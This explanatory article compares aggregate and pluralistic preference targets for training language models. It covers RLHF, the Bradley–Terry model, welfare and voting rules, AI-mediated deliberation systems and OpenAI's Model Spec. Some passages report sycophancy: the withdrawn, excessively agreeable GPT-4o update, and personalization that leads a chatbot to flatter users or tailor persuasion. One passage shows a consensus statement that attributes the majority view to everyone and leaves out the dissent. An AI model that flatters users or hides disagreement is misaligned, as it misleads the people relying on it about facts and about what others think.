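# Aggregate and Pluralistic Targets for AI Alignment: When to Use Each and How to Disclose the Choice

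## How models learn from people who disagree, and the two kinds of target

Developers who train an AI model on many people's judgments can give it an aggregate or a pluralistic target. An aggregate target is one combined preference, computed from many people's preferences, that the model should satisfy for everyone. A pluralistic target requires the model to present, adapt to or reproduce the differences among people's views. The choice matters wherever people disagree about what a good response is. It is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Most of the literature on the choice concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

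Suppose a user pastes a business plan into a chatbot and asks whether to quit a steady job for it. A blunt answer would be no, because the sales forecast is not believable. A cautious answer would list what has to go right, point out what the plan leaves uncertain and suggest showing it to an accountant. Ten people compare the two answers, and six prefer the blunt one while four prefer the cautious one. They all read the answers correctly but want different things from advice. Gârbacea (2026) uses the same six-to-four split in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* to argue against aggregate targets.

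### From comparisons to a trained model

After the first stage of training, a language model can do little more than continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar.

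Developers turn such a model into a usable assistant through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF has three steps. First, the developer trains the model to follow instructions. Second, annotators (people who judge model responses for training or evaluation) compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the response's score. Third, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from the starting model during this step.

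Developers ask for comparisons because people are far better at recognizing acceptable behavior than at explaining what makes it acceptable, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). The reward model then extends those judgments to responses that no annotator has seen. It has to extend them a long way because, as Gârbacea notes, even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments for models that serve people in hundreds of languages.

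RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model practices on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people differ on these matters, and there is seldom a checkable right answer, so disagreement is still a problem even though RLHF's role has shrunk.

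### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The probability that an annotator prefers y to z is then

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For the business plan, the fit scores the blunt answer higher than the cautious one by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because that gap gives a probability of 60%.

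Read literally, the formula implies that each response has one underlying strength and that people's choices are, in Lambert's phrase, a "noisy reflection" of it. On this account of disagreement, the four people who chose the cautious answer do not differ from the other six, and any of the ten, asked again, would pick the blunt answer with a probability of 60%. In the example, however, six people would pick the blunt answer every time and four never would. Both cases produce the same 60% share, and so the same scores. Halpern and colleagues' survey says the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) makes the same criticism of LMArena, a platform that ranks language models by fitting this formula to votes, because the fit implicitly assumes that every comparison comes from a generic or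 "average" person.

A developer can use the formula without believing the story. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains what the fit yields when the story is false. With enough data, the fitted scores approximate the real preference shares as closely as any set of scores could, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. With only two responses the approximation is exact, since some gap between scores matches any split short of unanimity. With three, an exact match may be impossible. For example, a middle answer to the business plan might say no and then name the two conditions under which it would be yes. If the six rank the answers blunt, middle, cautious, and the four rank them in reverse, every pair splits six to four. No set of scores can reproduce this, because gaps add up. If blunt beats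 middle with 60% and middle beats cautious with 60%, the formula forces blunt to beat cautious with about 69%. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit predicts about 57% for each neighboring pair and 63% for blunt against cautious.

Those errors are small, and the blunt answer still comes first, as the majority prefers. In an idealized setting, such a fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule, an old voting method. Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the formula holds exactly: for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses arise independently of each other. A developer can meet this condition by drawing one response from a "good" generator and the other from a "bad" one, but it is not guaranteed when annotators have opposed tastes.

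The last step of training can affect the four annotators who prefer the cautious answer more than fitting the scores does. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, the ideal result of that step gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β controls how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the starting model gives the blunt and the cautious answer equally often. With β at 1, the trained model gives the blunt answer 60% of the time, which happens to match the group's split. With β at 5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 10, 98%. Although the annotators' split hasn't changed, a modest lead in the scores has become near-uniform behavior, and the four get an answer they did not want almost every time they ask.

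### What an aggregate target produces

RLHF as developers commonly practice it therefore has an aggregate target. Any such target needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Social choice theory is the study of these rules. The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use its methods to decide which people give input, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it.

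The choice of rule can change the answer even when the preferences stay fixed. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which each person gets a value of 1 from their favorite answer, 1/2 from a compromise and 0 from their least favorite. A welfare function combines how well each person fares into one number to be maximized. If it adds up these values for the business plan, blunt scores 6, middle 5 and cautious 4, so everyone gets the blunt answer. If it counts only the worst-off person, blunt and cautious score 0 and middle scores 1/2, so everyone gets the middle answer. Both results satisfy an aggregate target, so choosing such a target does not commit a developer to majority rule. An objection to overriding the four people who prefer the cautious answer may therefore be an objection to the rule rather than to the aggregate target.

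### Three forms of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, and later work has largely kept its terms.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or the overwhelming majority accepts it. The chatbot would present every user with both the case for dropping the plan outright and the case for testing it first, whereas the middle answer blends the two positions into a third.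 Its response would not depend on the exact split, because four people in ten are a significant part of the population, just as six in ten are. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and setting the standard too low produces false balance, in which a fringe view appears equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each answer has would help, though Sorensen and colleagues observed in 2024 that language models struggled to do so.

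Steerable pluralism means that the model can faithfully adopt a perspective on request, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a single value. A user who asks for straight talk gets the blunt answer and one who asks for care gets the cautious answer, so all ten can have what they want if the model knows what that is. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress that a model should be judged by how faithfully it represents the requested perspective, because a model whose output changes with the request may still be acting out a stereotype. Somebody also has to decide which perspectives users can request, since few developers would want a model that adopts any perspective a user names. Gârbacea proposes bounded personalization, which adapts a model to each user within limits that are the same for all users. Tone and level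 of detail could vary, but factual accuracy and safety could not.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If asked about the business plan many times, the chatbot would answer bluntly 60% of the time and cautiously 40% of the time. This is a poor choice for giving advice, though it sounds like the fairest of the three. If users divide as the ten people do and the chatbot cannot tell them apart, a randomly chosen user has a 52% chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) of getting the answer they prefer, while giving everybody the blunt answer would satisfy 60%. Sorensen and colleagues mostly have other uses in mind, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before fielding it, where a model that always gave the majority's answer would be useless. They note that the model would also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to how common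 they are, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish what a model should do with disagreement from whose preferences define success. They use a hypothetical case to show that an answer to the first question can hide a failure on the second. Two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall share of 50%.

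The three forms can also conflict. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot gives every user both answers, while a distributional one gives each user one answer picked at random. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all their definitions, and they recommend different forms for different uses.

### Data, target and behavior are separate choices

In much of the argument over aggregation, people conflate three decisions: whether to pool the data, what target to set, and whether the model should behave the same way for every user.

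Pooled feedback is judgments from many annotators, merged into one dataset without regard to who made each one. Developers often have little alternative, because *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, found few public datasets that allow comparison of different people's judgments of the same item. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores with no annotator identities. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. The study used MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons, each judged twice by crowdworkers and twice by experts.

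A developer who keeps individual data can still aim at a single aggregate target. Zhong and colleagues' method records which party made each comparison, estimates a separate reward for each party, and then uses an explicit welfare function to pick one behavior for everyone. In their version of the three-answer example, the parties are of equal size, so the pooled comparisons are ties and don't distinguish the compromise from the other two answers. When the party labels are kept, a welfare function that protects the worst-off party selects the compromise. The paper calls this pluralistic alignment "in a collective-decision sense", which can mislead readers used to Sorensen's terms, because the method produces an aggregate target with an openly stated welfare function.

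Conversely, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) pursues a pluralistic target without annotator identities. The method trains a small set of weighted reward models instead of one. For any two responses, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. For the business plan, reward models with 60% of the weight would score the blunt answer higher, and those with the remaining 40% would score the cautious one higher. The method needs data on how annotators split on each comparison, but the paper does not claim that it recovers the real groups behind the split. The paper proves that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error that a developer will tolerate.

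The developer then trains a separate version of the language model with each reward model in the set, and must decide how to use these versions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues list several options. The system can show the user a range of answers, condense those answers into one consensus statement, follow the user's declared preference, or draw a version at random according to the weights. The first two options give every user the same output, as does Overton pluralism in general, so a pluralistic target need not involve personalization.

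An aggregate target also doesn't require the model to give everyone the same output. If annotators broadly agree that a chatbot should be blunt with people who ask for bluntness, a single reward model fitted to pooled data will learn to reward that, and a user who asks for bluntness will get a different answer from one who doesn't. Sorensen and colleagues allow that ordinary RLHF may produce some pluralism in this way, to the extent that people prefer it. But a single reward model cannot serve the six and the four differently when their prompts are the same and the model has no other information about them.

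The dispute is over which target a developer should set, and for what purpose. Gârbacea holds that aggregation fails the four and that personalizing would help them without making the six worse off. On the other side, shared standards that outsiders can audit are valuable, and a system must sometimes choose one action, as Wu and Bodhwani grant. The choice depends largely on whether an output binds everyone or reaches users one at a time, and on whether a given disagreement reflects differing values or somebody's error. Both sides also need to know how training on pooled data handles a split, and whether that data can reveal who is on each side of it. Some critics reject the premise, shared by both sides, that models should aim at preferences. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose the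 make-up of their subgroups, which raises the question of whether such a rule could be neutral between the targets.

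## The case for aggregate preferences when one decision binds everyone

The strongest ground for an aggregate target is that some decisions have one outcome that applies to everyone, so nobody can settle a disagreement by giving each side what it wants. Examples include a town's budget, a rule that decides who gets the next donated kidney, a statement issued in a group's name, and a platform's rule about which posts to remove. A chatbot doesn't face this constraint when it can answer two users differently.

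When one decision binds everyone, some procedure will turn many preferences into one choice. Declining to pick a procedure leaves the choice to whoever wrote the software, or to an accident of the data. Halpern and colleagues say that fitting a reward model's single set of scores to conflicting judgments fixes trade-offs between people's values while obscuring how it does so. An explicit procedure is better because people can inspect, contest and change it. If it gives everyone's preferences equal weight, the losers also have a reason to accept the result.

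That last step is a moral premise, and people who think that experts or those most affected should count for more will reject it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* adds the practical points that people are more likely to accept a system that took their input, and that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important on factual questions.

The 2026 essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, the allocation system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it accounted for urgent cases. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The explicit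 rule gave critics specific criteria to object to, but the process of replacing it still took 20 years.

### One set of preferences, three answers

The argument shows that a binding decision needs an explicit rule, but it does not show which rule to use. Suppose ten residents must choose one of three budget plans, and each plan can be scored by how good it is for each resident. Six residents share one set of interests, and the other four share another.

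| Plan | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Total | Value to the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| R | 5 | 9 | 66 | 5 |

A majority vote picks P, because six of the ten residents rank it first. R has the largest total, and the worst-off resident does best under Q. Nobody can follow the instruction "use the aggregate" until it specifies which of these rules to apply.

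The example also shows the difference between a majority decision, a compromise and a consensus, terms that people often use interchangeably. P is a majority decision, which most people want and the rest may hate. Q is a compromise because it is everybody's second choice. A consensus depends on what people accept, so the table cannot show whether one exists. All ten might come to accept Q after talking it over, or P because the four believe that the majority should decide. Researchers who build consensus-finding systems often use "consensus" more loosely to mean agreement among a large part of a group.

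The total and the worst-off position are the two ends of a single family of welfare functions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, write it as follows, where u₁ to uₙ are the values of an option to each of n people:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α ≥ 0 sets how much the function penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the formula gives the plain average, which ranks options in the same order as the total. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so W is instead the nth root of the product of all the values. As α grows without limit, W approaches the value to the worst-off person. Economists call the α = 0 case utilitarian and the limiting case Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

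For the budget, R scores highest at α = 0, with 6.6 against 6.4 for P and 6 for Q. At α = 1, R still leads with 6.3, while P has dropped to 4.0. Q overtakes R at about α = 2.4 and stays ahead at higher values. The residents' preferences don't determine whether α should be 2 or 3, so a developer who promises to maximize welfare still has to choose a value and defend it.

P does not win at any value of α. Majority voting lies outside the family because it uses only the order in which people rank the plans, so it does not account for how little P is worth to the four. But welfare functions assume that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's, and they may reward people who exaggerate, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out. If the six said that R was worth 4 to them instead of 5, its total would fall to 60 and P would win. Rankings leave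 less room for exaggeration, but they do not produce a single answer either. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.

### Systems that write a statement for a group

Bakker and colleagues used welfare functions to choose among statements that a language model drafted for a group to endorse. They asked 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups, to write short opinions on policy questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. The language model read each group's opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements. A reward model then used each person's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. Unlike the usual reward model, this one can give the same statement a high score for one person and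 a low score for another. A welfare function combined the predictions to choose a statement, which the group's members rated on a seven-point scale.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without the extra training more than 70% of the time. The best of its statements also beat the best-liked opinion by another group member 65% of the time. Groups began about half the rounds split on the question, and in 41% of those rounds at least one candidate statement won at least mild agreement from everyone. When the researchers left out a member's opinion without saying so, that member agreed with the result about half a point less but rated its quality about as highly. So the statements reflected the views of the people who had contributed, and were not just well written.

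Changing the welfare function, however, made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the most dissatisfied member's agreement. Bakker and colleagues observe that statements chosen for the best average already pleased dissenters more than the alternatives did. Another likely reason is that welfare functions can select different options only when the options differ as much as P, Q and R do, and sixteen drafts written by one model to win agreement may not differ that much. The choice of rule may therefore still matter for budgets.

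Two years later, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented a successor that replaced the welfare function with a vote. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work concerns how free discussion can lead to agreement. The system works in these steps:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question.
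2. A language model drafts 16 statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The Schulze method, a ranked voting rule, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats the process to produce several winners.
4. The people themselves rank those winners, and the Schulze method picks one.
5. Everyone writes a critique of the chosen statement, the system drafts revised versions, and the group ranks those.

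The experiments involved 5,734 participants. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant offered a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred, and chose the system's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest win because the mediators, though motivated, were amateurs. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. The majority's lead over the minority within a group also grew by about eight percentage points as opinions shifted, but it did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

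The most relevant result for binding decisions is the weight given to minority opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured where each group statement fell between the two sides of a question and estimated how much weight each side's opinions had carried. Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. The procedure as a whole gave dissenters somewhat more than their numerical share, though people's own views still tended to shift toward the majority.

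The researchers repeated the study with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

Giving each predicted ranking one vote treats people equally only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The essay also says that the system's outputs are proposals for people to approve or reject, not binding policy. The experiments therefore show that software can find wording that a small group will endorse, but not how people would behave if the result determined their taxes.

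Both systems have to keep individual data because the reward model works from each person's opinion. Tessler and colleagues also published the human feedback they used for training. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which AI agents take part on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, may propose a statement, and ranks everybody's proposals. The Schulze method then picks a single winner. The platform goes further than the other two systems by storing every opinion and ranking, showing how the rankings are distributed, and recalculating the winner whenever a user corrects what an agent wrote.

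### Systems that select and allocate

On the social network X, Community Notes lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. A note either appears under a post or does not, so the users who rate it face one shared outcome. X does not decide by counting votes. As Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, software fits a formula to everyone's ratings of every note:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

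The software infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without asking about politics. If six raters from one camp praise a note and four from the other reject it, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the praise, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both camps praise it, viewpoint cannot explain the praise, so the score rises. Only notes with a high enough score appear. This is an aggregate rule, but a majority cannot get a note shown by numbers alone. The rule depends on individual records because the software learns each rater's viewpoint from that person's ratings of many notes.

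*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz et al., 2026) cites evidence that such notes reduce engagement with misinformation, but points out that the method offers no formal guarantees. The method also leaves a post uncorrected by default when the camps disagree, even if the note is accurate, which favors whoever benefits from the post.

WeBuildAI comes closest to a working allocation rule. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues built it in 2019 with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food from donors to organizations that serve people in need. Each donation can go to only one place at a time. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the nonprofit's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance from the donor and the poverty of the area. The researchers used these answers to build a separate model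 of each participant's priorities. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the eligible organizations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings into a list of recommendations.

WeBuildAI keeps individual preferences separate until the moment of decision, and anyone can see which models favored which recipient. It departs from the argument above in that its participants did not want every group to count equally and gave the most weight to the nonprofit's staff. An explicit rule makes unequal weights visible, but the people concerned may still choose them.

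### Whether minorities need a veto or an exemption

Counting everyone equally does not protect four people from six who outvote them every time. An objector may say that on some matters a minority should be able to block a decision or opt out of it, and that no way of combining preferences can replace that protection.

Chooi and colleagues make a related criticism of the Habermas Machine. If one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, the Schulze method always picks it. It would therefore choose P for the budget, however little P was worth to the four. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities carried weight, but that finding is an average over many groups, so a minority in any particular group may still carry none.

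As a remedy, Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. For a coalition with 60% of the voters, the threshold is 40%. The core consists of the options that no coalition can block.

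In the budget example, the four all prefer Q and R to P. Those are two-thirds of the plans, more than the 60% the four need, so they can block P. The six all prefer P and Q to R, which is again two-thirds and more than the 40% they need, so they can block R. Nobody can block Q, so the compromise is the only plan in the core. We can find it from people's rankings without measuring how much better off each person would be.

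A proportional veto also can't end in deadlock. If any single resident could veto any plan, the existing budget might stay in force forever, which would favor those who like it. Chooi and colleagues prove that under a slightly relaxed version of their rule, some options always survive, even when there are infinitely many possible options, as with written statements.

The veto's weakness is that its strength depends on which options are listed. If six of eight plans were copies of P, the four would prefer only a quarter of the list to P, and their veto would fail. When a language model drafts the options, whoever controls the model influences how much power each minority has. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the options. They also show that ignoring how often an option appears is risky. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that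 insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, but a small minority can block it under the proportional veto.

In tests on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, the Schulze method and plurality voting sometimes chose statements that sizable coalitions could block. Language models asked to write common-ground statements did well, except when they were poorly matched to the population. Nobody yet knows whether the same pattern would hold for real groups.

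When the law lets some people opt out of a rule, that part of the decision no longer binds everyone, so the argument from shared outcomes doesn't apply to it. Exemptions therefore limit the argument's scope but don't refute it. They are possible for some decisions and not for others. A platform could hide a type of post only from users who ask it to, but a town can't spend the same money on a road for six residents and a clinic for the other four.

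Somebody must also decide who qualifies for an exemption, and that decision binds everyone. A defender of aggregation can argue that exemptions only move the problem to this earlier decision, which is partly right. But some protections may rest on a person's rights rather than on anybody's preferences. Proportional vetoes also do little for individuals. In a group of ten, one resident could block a plan only by preferring more than 90% of the alternatives to it. If individuals need protection against everyone else, it has to come from limits on what the group may decide.

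### Whether consensus statements hide dissent

An aggregate rule can also make a group look more unanimous than it is. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone might present a consensus statement as everybody's view, or use it to justify actions that the group never approved. An example in their paper shows how easily this could happen. When asked whether to lower speed limits, two of three participants were broadly content with the current limits and one wanted them lowered to reduce pollution and deaths. The system wrote, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," then called for stricter enforcement and for educating people about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included a weakened version of the dissenter's reasons, but it attributed the majority's view to everyone and did not mention the disagreement.

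Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), traces the problem to the design of the Habermas Machine. Its procedure always ends with a group statement, so participants can never conclude that their positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández argues that, for Habermas himself, people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that high rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model produced a framing vague enough for everyone to accept.

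Tessler and colleagues' data do not settle that question. Groups that saw mediated statements converged and groups that only read one another's opinions did not, so the statements had some effect, but either good arguments or clever framing could have caused it. The cause may not matter to a committee that only needs a text all its members will sign, but it does matter if officials cite the text as proof that the public has changed its mind.

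Defenders can reply that hiding dissent is a fault in how people report a result, and that reporting can improve. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". To report the budget result honestly, the town would say that it adopted Q, that nobody ranked Q first, and that six residents preferred P and four preferred R. The town can report this only if it has kept the individual rankings, because pooled comparisons cannot show who would object.

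*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) would restrict the software's role further, allowing AI to find agreement among positions people have written themselves but not to write the consensus. The paper cites an experiment in which showing people accurate charts of the distribution of opinion increased agreement across party lines. If that result holds more widely, reporting that people are divided would not necessarily divide them further.

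Keeping individual records helps only if they accurately reflect what people think. When Low and colleagues examined their platform, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from what they remembered of their users had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough. But when software supplies the opinions, some disagreement may be lost before any rule combines them, and neither a veto nor an honest report of the vote would restore it.

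## The case for aggregate preferences in a chatbot that serves everyone

A town has to pass one budget, but a chatbot can give blunt advice to users who want it and cautious advice to the rest. The argument that people who share an outcome need a single decision therefore doesn't cover most of what a chatbot writes. Defenders of one target for everyone also argue that the chatbot often knows nothing about the user, that outsiders can check it more easily against shared standards, and that some answers affect people outside the conversation. They add that adapting to each user encourages flattery and that one model costs less than many. Only some of these reasons support combining people's preferences. Most support uniform behavior, which a developer could also get from experts or written principles.

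### The unknown user

When someone opens a new conversation and pastes in a business plan, the chatbot has only the plan to go on. It still has to answer, so the developer needs a default behavior for when neither the user nor the business deploying the chatbot has asked for something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a default the model's "best guess" in that situation. Guessing what an unidentified user wants means estimating what users in general want, and a survey of users is better evidence of that than an expert's opinion. This reason for having one default leads more directly to aggregate preferences than any other.

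Aggregating preferences can favor a default that most people dislike. Suppose six of ten people want blunt answers and four want cautious ones, and a blunt answer does three times as much harm to someone who wanted caution as a cautious answer does to someone who wanted bluntness. A blunt default then does 4 × 3 = 12 units of harm and a cautious one does 6 × 1 = 6, so the cautious default is better. The choice also depends on who will speak up. If people who like bluntness readily ask for it and people who want gentler advice seldom do, a cautious default means the six each have to write one extra sentence, while a blunt default leaves the four with the wrong answer. Simple comparisons of two responses don't record how much people mind or whether they would ask.

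A default can also be pluralistic. The chatbot could present both cases to every user it doesn't know, or ask which kind of advice the person wants. The argument for aggregate preferences also weakens as chatbots come to know their users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI's October 2026 rules include new guidance on using past chats and memories.

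### Audit, equal treatment and accountability

OpenAI publishes its chatbot's intended behavior in its Model Spec, partly to help people tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake. It also argues that people need to understand why an AI system treats them as it does before they can challenge unfair treatment. OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. If every user had a different chatbot, testing one would reveal little about the others, and a developer could blame any complaint on that user's settings.

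A standard can be easy to audit without being based on anyone's preferences. Three lawyers could write one that is as easy to audit as one approved by a million voters. Written rules are also easier to inspect than a reward model, which stores its annotators' combined judgments in millions of numbers. Taken alone, the audit argument favors written principles over the pooled feedback that developers commonly use.

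Accountability is still a reason to use aggregate preferences. A developer that sets one standard for everyone makes a decision that binds everyone, so the case for counting each person's view applies. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from a similar idea, that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everybody. The case is weaker than it was for donated kidneys, though, because a standard for chatbots can leave many choices to the user.

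### People outside the conversation

In one prompt from OpenAI's research on public preferences, a manager who believes women are too emotional for leadership asks a chatbot how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Satisfying the manager would harm applicants who have no say in the conversation, so the chatbot needs a limit that holds whatever the user prefers. An aggregate that counted the applicants' preferences could supply that limit, but so could anti-discrimination law, which doesn't vary with who took a survey.

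Aggregating people's preferences about individual answers can give the wrong result. Many users might like help writing political messages tailored to a particular reader, yet object to an election in which everybody receives such messages. Ranking answers one at a time captures only the first preference. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its survey, which measured individual preferences on specific prompts and did not necessarily account for risks such as targeted political persuasion at scale. Effects on third parties therefore justify uniform limits, but they justify basing those limits on aggregate preferences only if people judge general policies as well as single answers.

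### Flattery, isolation and cost

A chatbot that learns what each user likes may learn to call an implausible sales forecast realistic. It may also stop mentioning views that the user dislikes, so that two people who ask the same question get different accounts of the dispute. Knowing what persuades a particular person would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate them. To address these problems, OpenAI makes objectivity a default that only an explicit request can change. OpenAI believes this keeps any shift in factual stance visible to the user.

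The remedy is to limit what a model may infer about a user, which doesn't require combining people's preferences. Personalization could make flattery worse, but a target based on everyone's approval can also produce it, because many people enjoy being flattered. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its shared GPT-4o model that had made it excessively agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, attributes part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

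Cost is the weakest reason to use aggregate preferences. The cost of training and testing thousands of models rules out a separate model for each user, but a single model can still follow different instructions and remember different preferences. Pooling preferences does reduce the data needed from each user, since a new user benefits from other people's judgments before giving any. That supports starting with an aggregate and replacing it as the chatbot learns more.

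### What developers fix and what users can change

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one set of defaults and let users change many of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules have the most authority, and neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, such as on helping to cause catastrophic harm. System rules come next, followed by instructions from businesses and users, along with defaults that businesses and users can change only explicitly. Guidelines have the least authority, and a hint is enough to change them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing.

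Tone and style are guidelines, whereas truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which require an explicit request to override. OpenAI also promises that in ChatGPT, customization, personalization and localization will never override principles above the guideline level, except where the law requires localization.

The October 29, 2026 version of the Model Spec leaves more of the style to the user. It groups the rules under five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's agency and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed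 style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. It kept objectivity as a stronger default. The model may argue from one point of view if a user requests it, but not because it guesses that the user would like to hear it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged and the firmest commitments exactly as before. He quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. For the business plan, the model would adapt the tone of its advice to the user but give the same verdict on the sales forecast.

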